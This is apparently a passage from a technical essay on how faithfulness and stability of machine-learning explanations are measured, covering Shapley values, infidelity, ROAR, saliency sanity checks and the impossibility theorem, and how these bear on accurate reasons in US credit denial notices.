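$$\phi_i=\sum_{S\subseteq N\setminus\{i\}}\frac{|S|!\,(d-|S|-1)!}{d!}\,\big[v(S\cup\{i\})-v(S)\big]$$

where $N$ is the set of all $d$ features and $v(S)$ is the model's score when only the features in $S$ are present. The fraction is the probability that exactly the features in $S$ come before $i$ in a random order, so this is the same averaging over orders as in the debt and income example.

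Three features can be added in six orders. Missed payments come before the card balance in three of them and add 0.6 each time. In the other three they come after it and add nothing, so their Shapley value is 0.3. The card balance likewise gets 0.3. A short history always adds 0.2. The three values sum to 0.8, the gap between the applicant's 0.9 and the 0.1 of an applicant with no problems.

Removing only the missed payments does not change the score, although their Shapley value of 0.3, read as a prediction, implies that it should fall by 0.3. The calculation is correct, but it divides a joint effect between two features, so neither share equals the change in the score when one feature changes and the other stays the same.

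Yeh, Hsieh and colleagues (2019), in *On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity of Explanations*, turn this type of discrepancy into a score. Infidelity is the average squared difference between the predicted and actual change over a chosen set of perturbations $I$:

$$\text{infidelity} = \mathbb{E}_{I}\Big[\big(\phi^{\top} I - [s(x)-s(x-I)]\big)^2\Big]$$

In the loan example, $I$ marks which features the tester removes, and $\phi^{\top} I$ is the sum of their attributions. If the tester removes one feature at a time, the Shapley values are off by 0.3, 0.3 and 0, for an infidelity of 0.06. The attribution (0, 0, 0.2) has an infidelity of 0, the best possible value, even though it assigns zero to the two features that together account for two thirds of the score.

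The order reverses if the tester also removes features in groups. With all seven combinations weighted equally, the Shapley values have an infidelity of about 0.05 and the attribution (0, 0, 0.2) has about 0.10. No three numbers could get a perfect score over all seven, because missed payments and card balance would each need a value of 0, but their values would also need to sum to 0.6. Jacovi and Goldberg point out that tests of this general type assume that features contribute independently, and the "or" in the loan model breaks that assumption.

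Yeh and colleagues also show that several existing explanation methods are each optimal under a different choice of perturbations. The model's gradient (its rate of change in each feature) is the best explanation when the perturbations are tiny changes to single features. A method that replaces one feature at a time with zero is best when the perturbations do the same, and Shapley values are best under a particular weighting of feature groups. The choice of perturbations therefore partly determines which method scores best, and the person choosing them may not realise this.

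Bhatt, Weller and Moura (2020), in *Evaluating and Aggregating Feature-based Model Explanations*, use a correlation in place of the squared difference. They fix a group size $n$, remove many groups $S$ of that size, and check whether larger attributions go with larger drops:

$$\text{faithfulness} = \operatorname*{corr}_{|S|=n}\Big(\sum_{i\in S}\phi_i,\; s(x)-s(x^{\setminus S})\Big)$$

The Shapley values for the loan model's three features are 0.3, 0.3 and 0.2. Removing each feature alone lowers the model's output by 0, 0 and 0.2, so the correlation between attributions and drops is −1. For pairs of features, the attributions sum to 0.6, 0.5 and 0.5 and the drops are 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2, so the correlation is +1. The same explanation of the same decision can therefore get the lowest or the highest possible score, depending on how many features are removed at once.

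### What it means to remove a feature

Most models can't process an application with a blank in it, so a tester who removes a value has to replace it with another. The loan calculations above used favourable values. Suppose the tester instead uses the values of a typical recent applicant, who has a high card balance but no missed payments and a long history. The sufficiency of "missed payments" stays at 0.2, but that of "short history" falls from 0.6 to 0, because the replacement values now include a high card balance, which triggers the penalty. "Short history" is now the better rationale by sufficiency, although the model, the applicant and both rationales have not changed. The Shapley values also change, from (0.3, 0.3, 0.2) to (0, 0, 0.2).

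*Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) makes the same point with a model that multiplies two inputs, both equal to 1. Against a baseline of (0, 0), each input gets half the credit. Against (1, 0), the second input gets all of it. Both answers are correct for their baselines. The survey separates three meanings of "absent", each of which defines $v(S)$ differently:

- **A single reference.** The tester replaces the absent features with fixed values, such as zeros or the average applicant's: $v(S)=f(x_S, b_{\bar S})$.
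- **A population.** The tester draws the replacements from a reference group $\mathcal{D}$ many times and averages the outputs: $v(S)=\mathbb{E}_{b\sim\mathcal{D}}[f(x_S,b_{\bar S})]$.
- **A conditional average.** The tester averages only over cases that match the applicant on the features still present: $v(S)=\mathbb{E}[f(X)\mid X_S=x_S]$.

If the reference group is the population that supplied the data, the second and third agree only when the features are independent of one another, which they rarely are in loan applications.

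The first two options can create impossible inputs. For example, a tester might set the length of an applicant's credit history to zero but leave in a missed payment from four years ago. The training data contains no such applicants, so the model's output for them may be close to arbitrary. The conditional average avoids this problem, but it is hard to estimate when there are many features. It can also assign importance to a feature that the model doesn't use, if that feature predicts one that the model does use.

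Unrealistic inputs are easy to see in images. Petsiuk and colleagues note that restoring an oval patch of pixels to a plain background can lead a classifier to predict a balloon. A blurred background has fewer sharp edges and makes this less likely, and it raised the insertion scores of every method they compared. They found blurring unsuitable for deletion, because a good classifier can fill in a small blurred region from its surroundings, so they replaced the deleted pixels with a constant value. *Making Sense of Dependence* (2022) prefers deletion to insertion because deletion starts from the real image, while its version of insertion starts from a black one. The paper's own explanation method scored best on deletion, and Petsiuk and colleagues' method did well on insertion.

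Unrealistic inputs can sharply reduce a model's accuracy. Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, replaced a random 90% of the pixels in each image with a constant value, and an image classifier's accuracy fell from 76.68% to 0.5%. The same type of network, trained from scratch on images altered this way, reached 63.53%. The remaining pixels therefore still contained most of the information needed, and the first network's accuracy fell largely because the altered images were unlike any it had seen.

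### Retraining the model

Hooker and colleagues built a test, ROAR ("remove and retrain"), around this finding. The tester uses the explanation method to rank the pixels of every training and test image by importance, replaces the top 10%, 30% or more with the image set's average colour, and trains a new model on the altered images. If the method found the important pixels, the new model should be much less accurate. By this standard, several popular methods were no better than choosing pixels at random. Two methods that combine many noisy estimates, SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad, did far better than chance.

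In a test on artificial data, the researchers deliberately ranked twelve useless features above the four useful ones. Without retraining, accuracy fell quickly as they removed the useless features, which would have made this bad ranking look good. With retraining, accuracy did not fall until they began removing the useful features.

Retraining takes computing time, and it also means the tester measures a different model from the one the explanation was about. If two features contain the same information and one is removed, the new model can use the other, and accuracy won't fall even if the original model relied heavily on the removed one. *Full-Gradient Representation for Neural Network Visualization* (2019) adds that the new model can learn from the positions of the missing pixels.

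Song, Cha and Seo (2023), in *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, improved ROAR scores by blurring the finished importance maps with a standard filter. The filter had no access to the model or the image, so it couldn't add information about the model. Yet blurring lowered the retrained accuracy, and so improved the ROAR score, in 76 of 81 comparisons, though some of the differences were small. The same pattern appeared in 78 of 81 comparisons with ROAD, a variant of the test designed to reduce distortions from removal.

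The likely reason is that blurred maps remove pixels in solid patches. On a dataset of bird photos, a retrained model reached 71% accuracy when half of each image was removed as randomly scattered pixels, but 28% when half was removed as one random rectangle. Neither removal method uses any knowledge of the model, so a good ROAR score can come from the shape of the highlighted region.

### Planting a known answer

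Another approach is to build a test case where the right explanation is already known. *A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods* (2026) distinguishes two meanings of "right": the features that determine the correct label in the data, and the features that influence the model's output. Faithfulness concerns the second, so knowing how the data was generated isn't enough, because a trained model may have learned to use different features.

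*How to Evaluate and Refine your CAM* (2026) describes a benchmark that places circles, squares and triangles on busy backgrounds from *Where's Waldo?* pictures and treats the pixels of the shape as the correct explanation. The networks classify about 99% of the test images correctly, even though the backgrounds in those images did not appear in training. This accuracy makes it reasonable to assume that the networks rely on the shapes, but does not prove it.

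The assumption is weaker in *AGOP-IxG* (2026), which tests attributions on synthetic tables with twenty features. In the simplest dataset, the true contributions follow from a linear formula with five relevant features, but the attributions explain a neural network that is 92.1% accurate. On a dataset with interacting features, the network's accuracy is 84.0%. Counting only the cases that the network classified correctly helps, but the network can reach the right label in a different way, and an explanation that faithfully showed this would score lower.

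Lee, Wong and colleagues (2025), in *XAI-Units*, avoid this gap by constructing the network as well as the data. They set the weights by hand, so they know exactly what each network does. They borrow from unit tests in software engineering, each of which checks one small behaviour. One network computes a weighted sum, for example, and in another some features cancel the effect of others. When they ran common explanation methods on these networks, they also found a discrepancy in how a popular software library implemented one of the methods.

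Their collection includes a network that computes "or", with a reference attribution to compare against. The loan example suggests that such a reference depends partly on a convention, because someone who knows the lender's complete formula still has to choose how to divide 0.6 between missed payments and card balance. Good results on planted cases are evidence about the explanation method in general, but they don't show that its explanation of a particular refusal by the lender's actual model is faithful.

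### What the toolkits report

Testers rarely need to program these measures. Lee and colleagues cite a survey that ranks Quantus and OpenXAI among the most popular toolkits. Quantus is a Python package with more than 30 built-in measures of faithfulness and other properties. Users supply their own data and models. OpenXAI includes models trained on real datasets, a synthetic data generator, and a complete procedure for producing explanations and scoring them with measures that include PGI and PGU. XAI-Units adds data generators for tables, images and text. When a known attribution exists, XAI-Units usually reports the explanation's average squared error against it.

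*Evaluating Local Explainability Metrics for Machine Learning Models on Tabular Data* (2026) still takes its faithfulness measures from Quantus, one of the older toolkits. One of them, Faithfulness Estimate, disturbs features and computes the correlation, from −1 to 1, between the attributions and the changes in the prediction. The paper interprets −1 as meaning that every feature marked as important in the explanation was actually unimportant. This interpretation is risky because the loan model's Shapley values get a correlation of −1 when the tester removes one feature at a time, yet removing the two features they rank highest lowers the applicant's 0.9 by 0.6.

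Assessors who use the same settings can agree closely on these numbers, as they can on complexity scores for code, but it is much less clear what number would be good enough. Lee and colleagues note that these measures mostly give a rough comparison of explanation methods, and that without a known right answer there is usually no clear way to measure absolute quality. If a contract demanded "a faithfulness correlation of at least 0.8" without fixing the group size and the replacement values, the supplier could choose settings that pass.

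## Why faithfulness tests disagree, and how credit denial notices narrow the choice

If the common faithfulness tests usually agreed, the parties could write almost any of them into the contract, and the supplier's freedom to choose a test's settings would matter less. Researchers have been checking explanation methods, and the scores for them, since at least 2018, with mostly discouraging results.

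### Early checks on image explanations

Much of the early work concerned saliency maps, feature attributions for images that show each pixel's importance as a colour. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested whether these maps depend on the model at all. They replaced a trained image network's learned weights with random numbers, layer by layer from the output down, until none were left. A map that explains the trained network should change a lot during this process. In a companion test, they trained a network to memorise shuffled training labels and compared its maps with those of a normally trained network.

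The plain gradient and GradCAM passed. Guided Backpropagation and Guided GradCAM failed because their maps stayed almost the same when the weights were random. The Guided Backpropagation maps looked much like the output of an edge detector, a filter that traces outlines without using any network, so a developer who used them for debugging would mostly see the outlines in the photo.

For two other methods, the result depended on how the researchers compared the maps. With Integrated Gradients, the outline of a bird was still visible after they randomised several blocks of the network, and the ranking of pixels by absolute importance stayed similar. When they also counted the sign of each pixel's importance, the correlation with the original map fell to zero almost at once.

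*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) found that the results also depend on the images. When the pictures contained two objects and only one determined the label, Guided Backpropagation passed as well as the plain gradient did, so a failure may come partly from the dataset. Passing doesn't establish much either, since a map can change when the model changes and still misrepresent it.

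Tomsett, Harborne and colleagues (2019), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Metrics*, examined the scores themselves. They borrowed their approach from psychological testing, where a measure must be consistent to be valid. They trained one network on small photos of ten kinds of object, then used four explanation methods and an edge detector to make maps for 10,000 test images. They scored every map in three ways: by removing the most important pixels first, by removing the least important first, and by correlating each pixel's importance with the effect of changing only that pixel.

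To measure consistency, they treated each image as a judge that ranks the explanation methods, and computed Krippendorff's alpha:

$$\alpha = 1 - \frac{D_o}{D_e}$$

Here $D_o$ is the observed disagreement between the rankings and $D_e$ is the disagreement expected by chance. Researchers often regard values below 0.65 as unreliable. The highest value in the study was 0.48, which means that the observed disagreement was 52% of that expected by chance. Even that value was raised by including the edge detector, which ranked low fairly consistently. Without it, the highest alpha was 0.37.

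The scores also disagreed. Removing the most important pixels first ranked the methods in roughly the opposite order from removing the least important first. The edge detector did best on the least-important-first score, despite having no access to the network. Tomsett and colleagues suggest this is because an edge detector gives low importance to large patches of uniform colour, and replacing those patches removes little that the network relies on. A different method did best on the most-important-first score when they replaced pixels with random colours instead of the average colour.

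A low alpha doesn't necessarily mean that a score is faulty. One method may explain frogs better and another trucks, in which case their ranking should change from image to image. But certifying an explanation method on its average score is still a problem, because the average is a poor guide to which map to trust for the next image. Tomsett and colleagues note that their results, from one network and one dataset, show only that such scores *can* be unreliable.

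### What practitioners do when explanations conflict

Krishna, Han and colleagues interviewed 25 data scientists at US technology and financial companies for *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022). Of these, 22 almost always ran several explanation methods on the same prediction, and 21 had often seen the methods disagree. One recalled a loan denial where one method showed a bankruptcy counting towards the denial and another showed it counting against.

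Nearly all of them thought it pointless to compare the raw numbers, because a LIME slope and a SHAP share are different quantities. They looked at which features came top, in what order and with which sign, and the researchers based their measures on these comparisons. Suppose one method's top three features are debt, missed payments and income, and another's are debt, credit history and missed payments. Two of the three features match, so the "feature agreement" is 2/3. Only debt has the same position in both lists, so the "rank agreement" is 1/3.

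The researchers then compared six methods on four datasets. On news articles, most pairs of methods had a rank agreement below 0.1 for the top 11 words. On photos, LIME and a version of SHAP had a feature agreement of 0.95 on large patches of the image, but two gradient-based methods had a rank correlation of 0.001 on individual pixels. The methods disagreed more on a credit dataset with 20 features than on a criminal defendant dataset with seven features, possibly because more features can be ranked in more ways.

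In a separate online study, Krishna and colleagues showed participants pairs of explanations for the same prediction and asked which they would rely on if the two disagreed. In 86% of responses, participants either used an arbitrary rule, such as picking their favourite method, or didn't know what to do.

Two explanations can conflict without either being wrong if they answer different questions, but these practitioners had no test they trusted for checking whether this was so.

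### Graph networks and explanations that don't explain

More recent studies have found similar problems in graph neural networks (GNNs). A GNN's input is a graph, which is a set of connected items such as the atoms in a molecule and the bonds between them. An explanation usually picks out part of this graph. Azzolin, Longa and colleagues showed in *Reconsidering Faithfulness in Regular, Self-Explainable, and Domain Invariant GNNs* (2025) that existing faithfulness metrics for these networks are not interchangeable, so an explanation can do well on one and badly on another.

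They also proved that a perfectly faithful explanation is completely uninformative for ordinary GNNs that are injective, meaning that different graphs always produce different results. Every bond makes some difference in these networks, so presumably only the whole graph fully explains the result. The rationale that listed all three of the loan applicant's problems scored best for much the same reason. The proof does not cover modular GNNs, such as those that first select part of the graph and then predict from it.

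Those networks have a different weakness. In *GNN Explanations that do not Explain and How to find Them*, Azzolin, Teso and colleagues (2026) found that the selected part can have nothing to do with how the network reaches its answer, even when the answers are as accurate as possible. For example, the selecting stage could work out the answer itself and pass it on in code, picking one harmless part of the graph for "yes" and another for "no". An attacker could plant such explanations to hide the use of a sensitive attribute, but they also arise unintentionally.

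Most faithfulness metrics can fail to flag these explanations, though Azzolin and colleagues propose a new one that reliably flags them. Such a failure seems worse for certification than disagreement between tests, because an assessor who gets two conflicting results at least knows there is something to resolve.

### What the impossibility theorem proves

Better tests don't help if the explanation lacks the information its reader wants. In *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) proved that this can happen with attribution methods that are complete and linear. A method is complete if its attributions add up to the difference between the model's output for this input and the model's average output over a baseline. It is linear if, whenever a model adds up separate feature effects, each feature's attribution depends only on that feature's effect.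 SHAP and Integrated Gradients are both complete and linear.

Suppose a model scores applicants on income alone. An applicant who earns €30,000 scores 45, and the baseline is a person who earns €50,000 and scores 65. Completeness requires an attribution of −20 for income, however the model scores the incomes in between. In model A, the score rises by one point per €1,000. In model B, it falls by one point per €1,000 between €25,000 and €35,000, then climbs to 65 at €50,000. A raise of €2,000 would take the applicant to 47 under model A and 43 under model B. The attribution is −20 under both models, so nobody could tell from it whether the raise would help or hurt.

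The theorem generalises this to models with many features. Take two ways in which the output might respond to small changes in a feature, such as rising and falling, and any rule that uses only the attribution to decide between them. Then

$$\text{specificity} \le 1 - \text{sensitivity}$$

Sensitivity is the probability that the rule answers "falling" for the worst-case falling model, and specificity is the probability that it doesn't answer "falling" for the worst-case rising model. A coin flip achieves 0.5 on both, so no such rule can guarantee more than random guessing does. The proof assumes that the baseline includes values beyond the small changes in question, and that the possible models include ones that bend the way model B does, as neural networks of reasonable size can.

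This worst-case result doesn't establish that SHAP misleads people about a typical lender's model, because training might rarely produce anything like model B. Bilodeau and colleagues therefore ran experiments on eight datasets, including one on credit approval. They tested how well attributions could predict whether raising a feature would raise the output, and whether the output was sensitive to the feature at all. SHAP and Integrated Gradients were close to random guessing in almost every case. Simpler methods, including LIME, did much better on some of the tabular data. On images, every method was close to chance.

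The theorem also doesn't cover some useful cases. Most attribution methods describe linear models correctly. A lender can build a model in which more income never lowers the score, which rules out model B and establishes the direction of income's effect without any attribution. This still wouldn't show whether a *small* raise helps, since a score that stayed flat up to €35,000 and then rose would get the same −20.

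It also doesn't limit people who can query the model directly. They can enter a €2,000 raise and see what it would do. Bilodeau and colleagues give an example with ten pixels that might contain a watermark. They calculate that roughly 20,000 model runs are enough to detect sensitivity to those pixels with over 90% probability and no false alarms, provided the output can't change too abruptly. The number of runs needed grows exponentially with the number of features that change together. They mainly advise defining the task concretely before choosing a method.

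### One requirement, many specifications

Shanklin and colleagues give similar advice about the tests. They call two tests rank-non-equivalent if, for some model and input, the tests put two explanations in opposite orders. The four-feature model in their proof has an output of 20, and they compare these three attributions:

| Attribution for features 1 to 4 | Top two features | Infidelity (lower is better) | Sufficiency (lower is better) | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) |
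|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12, 3, 2, 1 | 1 and 2 | 0 | 19 | 14 |
| 2, 4, 3, 1 | 2 and 3 | 25.5 | 13 | 15 |
| 2, 1, 4, 3 | 3 and 4 | 28 | 14 | 19 |

Each attribution comes first on one of the tests. The model isn't especially strange, since adding a feature never lowers its output.

They then rewrite eight existing tests in a common form, the faithfulness specification, which has three parts:

- the comparisons, meaning which altered inputs the tester sets against the original
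- the assessment, meaning what counts as agreement with the explanation at each comparison
- the aggregation, meaning how the results combine into one score

For infidelity, the comparisons are perturbations drawn from a chosen distribution, the assessment is the squared gap between the predicted and actual change, and the aggregation is the average. Comprehensiveness has only one comparison. The choice of group size, which moved the loan model's correlation from −1 to +1, is part of choosing the comparisons. Tests that retrain the model, such as ROAR, don't fit this form.

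Shanklin and colleagues consider three explanations for why the tests differ in these ways. Researchers might hold rival concepts of faithfulness, as people do of fairness. They might share a concept that is incomplete until someone fills in the details for a particular use. Or they might be trying to measure the same thing and differ only through measurement error. Better measuring techniques would resolve the differences only if the third explanation is right.

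They favour the incomplete requirement. Their main argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Faithfulness is a kind of accuracy, and accuracy can only be checked against a definite claim.
2. Rationales and attributions don't fix their own claim. A rationale might claim that the output depends on the named features, or that those features are enough to produce it. An attribution might predict changes in the output, rank the features, or just pick out the top few.
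3. The general demand for accuracy doesn't fix the claim either, so the explanation's purpose and use have to.
4. The requirement is therefore incomplete until someone specifies the claim for that use.

Premise 1 seems right, because nobody can check the words "missed payments" for accuracy until we read them as a statement such as "without the missed payments, the refusal score would have been lower".

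Premise 2 is convincing for rationales but less so for attributions. A Shapley value has an exact definition, so a statistician can read "missed payments: 0.3" as a complete claim about average increments over all orders. That claim was true of the earlier loan model. Shanklin and colleagues could reply that few people read the number this way, and they would surely be right about loan applicants. But then some of the incompleteness comes from how people use the numbers, and a supplier could remove that part by printing the definition next to each number, without making the explanation any more useful.

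Premise 3 works best when an explanation has one clear use. An applicant who wants to know what to fix and an auditor looking for discrimination may need different claims from the same list of reasons. In that case, "the use" doesn't determine which claims are needed.

The case against rival concepts is weaker. All eight tests judge an explanation by the model's outputs on particular inputs. Shanklin and colleagues treat this as evidence of a shared standard, but their framework admits only tests of this kind. They themselves describe a rival concept, in which a faithful explanation must match the network's internal steps, and no test based on it could have been in the sample. However, they limit their conclusion to tests within their scope, and with that limit it looks reasonable.

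They also argue that measurement error can't be the main explanation, because the common form reproduces each test's ranking exactly and the tests therefore define different quantities. This doesn't quite follow, since two intelligence tests can each have an exact scoring formula and still be rough measures of the same ability. The loan model provides better support. Missed payments were enough to produce most of the refusal score, but removing them changed nothing. A sufficiency test measures the first effect and a comprehensiveness test measures the second, so the difference between their results isn't measurement error.

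Miró-Nicolau, Jaume-i-Capó and Moyà-Alcover drew a harsher conclusion in a 2025 study that Shanklin and colleagues quote, writing that some fidelity metrics "are not reliable enough to be used in real scenarios". If the requirement is incomplete, part of the evidence for this view is weaker than it looks, because tests that measure different things should sometimes rank explanations differently.

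But a specification doesn't solve every problem. Shanklin and colleagues leave open whether the choice of replacement values belongs to the specification or to the measurement, and Tomsett and colleagues found that this choice alone changed which method scored best. The 2026 GNN study raises a bigger problem. An explanation unrelated to the network's answer is bad under any sensible specification, yet most metrics can miss it. A certifier would have to choose a specification first and then check that the test detects bad explanations, for instance by planting some.

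### Credit denials and the duty to give accurate reasons

US lenders face this problem in practice. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act, as amended in 1976, requires creditors to send an adverse action notice with the principal reasons when they turn down an application or make some unfavourable changes to existing credit. Regulation B implements the act, and an official interpretation explains the regulation.

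The interpretation, as Shanklin and colleagues quote it, requires reasons that "relate to and accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored". If the creditor uses a scoring system, the reasons must relate only to factors the system scored, and the creditor may not leave out any factor that was a principal reason. This is close to a legal demand for faithfulness, because a reason that sounds sensible but had no part in the score would break the rule.

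A creditor still doesn't have to describe how or why a factor counted against the applicant, and the interpretation doesn't prescribe a method for choosing the reasons. In its two examples, the creditor can name the factors on which the applicant fell furthest below either the average of all applicants or the average of those who scored at or slightly above the passing mark.

These methods can give different answers, as a scorecard with invented points shows:

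| Factor | Applicant's points | Average at or just above the passing mark | Shortfall | Average of all applicants | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Credit history | 10 | 20 | 10 | 21 | 11 |
| Debt | 12 | 18 | 6 | 27 | 15 |

Credit history comes first under one method and debt under the other, although both methods come from the official interpretation. An outside assessor would need to know which method the creditor had adopted to tell whether a notice was right.

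In 2022 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, the responsible regulator, clarified that the duty to give accurate reasons applies in full to decisions by complex algorithms. It withdrew its circulars on the subject in 2025, along with other guidance. In April 2026 it published a final rule that removed the "effects test" from Regulation B. The test had allowed challenges to practices that harm a protected group more than others, even without intent to discriminate.

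The statutory duty, the notification requirements, the interpretation's wording on accurate reasons and the ban on disparate treatment (treating people differently because of a protected characteristic) all remained in force. A lender that uses a neural network must still give applicants accurate reasons, although there is no longer a circular spelling out that complexity is no excuse for failing to do so.

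The legislative history gives the notices two purposes. Creditors who have to state their reasons should be less likely to discriminate, and applicants who know the reasons can improve their application or correct an error in it. Both purposes require accurate reasons, but not always the same ones.

### The Wells Fargo procedure

Nair, Feng and colleagues (2022), in *Explaining Adverse Actions in Credit Decisions Using Shapley Decomposition*, proposed a way to select the reasons. They worked at the US bank Wells Fargo, which later filed a patent application for the procedure. It starts from a model that predicts an applicant's probability of default, $p$, and works with the log-odds, $f = \ln\frac{p}{1-p}$. The lender picks an approved profile $x^A$ as a reference and divides the gap between it and the declined applicant $x^D$ among the inputs:

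$$f(x^D) - f(x^A) = \sum_k E_k$$

Each contribution $E_k$ is a Shapley value that uses the reference profile as the baseline. The paper calls this method B-Shap. The inputs with the largest contributions become the reasons.

The paper's example uses a neural network trained on 50,000 simulated credit card customers, with ten inputs. The lender declines anyone whose predicted probability of default is above 25%. One declined applicant has a probability of 85.8%, and the largest contributions are:

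| Input | Share of the gap |
|---|---|
| Number of accounts 30 or more days late in the past year | 31% |
| Amount past due | 29% |
| Length of credit history | 27% |
| Number of late accounts in the past six months | 17% |

A notice with room for two reasons would list late accounts and overdue amounts, which is nearly the same reason twice. Nair and colleagues therefore merge closely related inputs. Late payment as a group then gets 76% of the gap and length of credit history gets 30%, so a two-reason notice would include both. (The shares exceed 100% because the applicant's balances count slightly in their favour.)

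Merging also avoids some of the impossible applicants created by changing only one of two closely related inputs. *Sum-of-Parts* (2023) gives another argument for groups. It proves that ordinary attributions can't represent even some very simple functions when the features include a single correlated group, and gives a positive result for attributions to whole groups.

But a group's contribution needs its own calculation. In log-odds, the three late-payment inputs contribute a total of 4.546 when treated separately and 4.476 as a group. *Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models* (2026) notes that a group's Shapley value need not equal the sum of its members' values. It adds that a group may be too broad to identify the reason to give in the notice. If revolving credit has a large contribution, the problem could be high utilisation, a high balance or a low limit.

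### Which choices the setting justifies

Nair and colleagues observe that their method works with any reference profile. The contributions always add up to the gap, though, so the arithmetic can't reveal a badly chosen profile. Shanklin and colleagues use the procedure to see how far a concrete setting can fill in an incomplete requirement. They show that the procedure's ranking of notices is equivalent to a particular faithfulness specification, then ask what would justify the comparisons in it.

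They think credit denial notices favour a reference close to the approval threshold. A notice explains why the lender declined an application, and applicants want to know where they fell short of qualifying. One of the interpretation's two examples also uses people at or slightly above the passing mark. Nair and colleagues allow such a reference, but their example uses a much stronger profile, with each input at its 75th percentile and a default probability of 1.6%.

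The example's numbers suggest that this could matter a lot. A second declined applicant has a default probability of 29.4%, or −0.88 in log-odds. The approval threshold is at −1.10 and the reference profile is at −4.12. The applicant missed approval by only 0.22, but the procedure divides the full 3.24 gap to the reference profile among the factors. About 93% of that gap lies between the threshold and the reference profile, so a factor could top the list without mattering much near the threshold.

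The legal support for a near-threshold reference is weaker than the other grounds. Regulation B seems to permit this reference without requiring it, since the interpretation's other example uses the average of all applicants. Nair and colleagues also point out two practical difficulties with using the nearest profile on the threshold as each applicant's reference. The lender has to explain a different comparison to every customer, and the threshold's position is itself estimated from data. An average of people who only just qualified would at least be the same for everyone.

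The setting gives much less guidance about factors that interact. Shanklin and colleagues describe an applicant with four problems. A short credit history and heavy use of existing credit raise the log-odds by 4, but only when they occur together. Delinquency adds 3 by itself, and recent credit inquiries add 2.5.

| Factor | B-Shap contribution | Reduction from correcting this factor alone |
|---|---|---|
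| Short credit history | 2 | 4 |
| High utilisation | 2 | 4 |
| Delinquency | 3 | 3 |
| Credit inquiries | 2.5 | 2.5 |

B-Shap splits the joint effect evenly, so a two-reason notice lists delinquency and inquiries, but correcting either of the other two factors would help this applicant more. If the utilisation figure in the applicant's file is wrong, the notice gives them no reason to check it.

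Ranking factors by the effect of correcting each one alone would fix this case but fail in others. If a penalty applies when *either* of two factors is bad, as in the earlier loan model, and both are bad, correcting one changes nothing, so neither would be listed. Shanklin and colleagues don't offer a replacement rule, and they leave the assessment and aggregation for future work. They conclude that anyone who uses the B-Shap ranking has to explain why dividing up joint effects should decide which reasons an applicant sees. A lender could perhaps report an interacting pair as one reason, which would rank first here with a contribution of 4, but it would then need a rule for when to merge factors.

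Other companies offer tools for generating these reasons. FinRegLab, a US research organisation, worked with Laura Blattner and Jann Spiess to test such tools in *Machine Learning Explainability & Fairness* (2023). Shanklin and colleagues note that those tests assessed the reasons by different criteria from the specification behind the Wells Fargo procedure. A tool that did well on one would not necessarily do well on the other.

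If a lender published its reference profile, its groups of inputs and its rule for interactions, an assessor with access to the model could recompute a random sample of notices and check that they follow the published method. But a competitor with an identical model and a different rule for interactions could pass the same audit while giving some of the same applicants different reasons.

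## Stable explanations and explanations with proofs

Even a single lender that always follows the same rule can give one applicant different reasons, because many explanation methods use random sampling and may produce a different list on each run. An explanation is stable if similar inputs, or repeated runs on one input, yield similar explanations. *What Makes a Good Explanation?* notes that users often assume an explanation also applies to inputs they see as similar. Stability appeals to certifiers because they can measure it without knowing the right explanation.

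### Measuring stability

For similar inputs, Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola (2018), in *On the Robustness of Interpretability Methods*, proposed a local Lipschitz estimate. It compares the explanation $E(x)$ with the explanations of all inputs within a distance $\epsilon$ and keeps the worst case:

$$\hat{L}(x)=\max_{\|x-x'\|\le\epsilon}\frac{\|E(x)-E(x')\|}{\|x-x'\|}$$

A lower value means a more stable explanation. The applicant with €9,000 of debt had attributions of −14 for debt and −6 for income. Suppose an otherwise identical applicant owes €9,500 and has attributions of −16 and −6. If debt is measured in thousands of euros, the explanations differ by 2 and the inputs by 0.5, so the ratio is 4. If debt is measured in euros, the ratio is 0.004. A contract therefore has to fix the units as well as the threshold. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola say that no single value is ideal, and they use the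 measure only to compare methods.

Finding the worst neighbour is also difficult. The paper limited its search to 200 evaluations for most methods and only 40 for LIME and SHAP, which are slow to run. A search that stops early can miss the worst neighbour and make the explanation look more stable than it is, so a supplier has little reason to search hard.

They still found plenty of instability. In one case, they altered a photo of a bull mastiff so slightly that the network's probability for the breed fell from 0.7308 to 0.7307, yet the two saliency maps were very different.

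An assessor can run an explanation method repeatedly and compare the top-ranked features. *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP* (2026) gives an example in which a model refuses a loan with high confidence, yet two runs of the same SHAP estimator share none of their top three features. Exact Shapley values wouldn't vary like this, but they take too long to compute for many models, so the software estimates them from samples. The paper also shows that measures based on the size of the attributions can indicate stability even when the top features differ. This could easily happen if several features have nearly equal attributions, since tiny changes would then reorder them.

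Studies disagree about which methods are more stable. *Measuring Explainer Stability via Attribution Separability* (2026) found that SHAP's rankings were generally more stable than LIME's, while DiCE, a counterfactual method, came close to a random baseline. But *Feature Importance Depends on Properties of the Data* (2025), which used a different measure, found that LIME was the most stable of six methods on a German credit dataset. In *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations* (2026), two LIME runs on the same inputs had a rank correlation of 0.944, so rerunning LIME doesn't always change its rankings much. Stability results for one model and dataset probably shouldn't be applied to another.

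A supplier can make every run identical by fixing the random seed. Two assessors would then get the same list, but a different seed might have given the applicant different reasons. A better requirement would be that the same top three features appear in, say, 95 of 100 runs with different seeds. The supplier can usually achieve this by taking more samples.

### When a faithful explanation should change

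Stability cannot be the only criterion, because a method that gives every applicant the explanation "your debt was too high" is perfectly stable but worthless. A more awkward problem is that faithful explanations sometimes have to be unstable.

Suppose a lender's model deducts 30 points for a low income and ignores missed payments when an applicant owes up to €10,000. Above that amount, it deducts 30 points for missed payments and ignores income. Two applicants both have low incomes and missed payments, but one owes €9,999 and the other €10,001. The faithful attributions for income and missed payments are (−30, 0) for the first applicant and (0, −30) for the second. These attributions differ by about 42, while the debts differ by €2, or 0.002 in thousands of euros, so the ratio is more than 21,000. The ratio grows without limit as the two debts approach the boundary from either side. An explanation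 that gave both applicants (−15, −15) would be stable but wrong for both.

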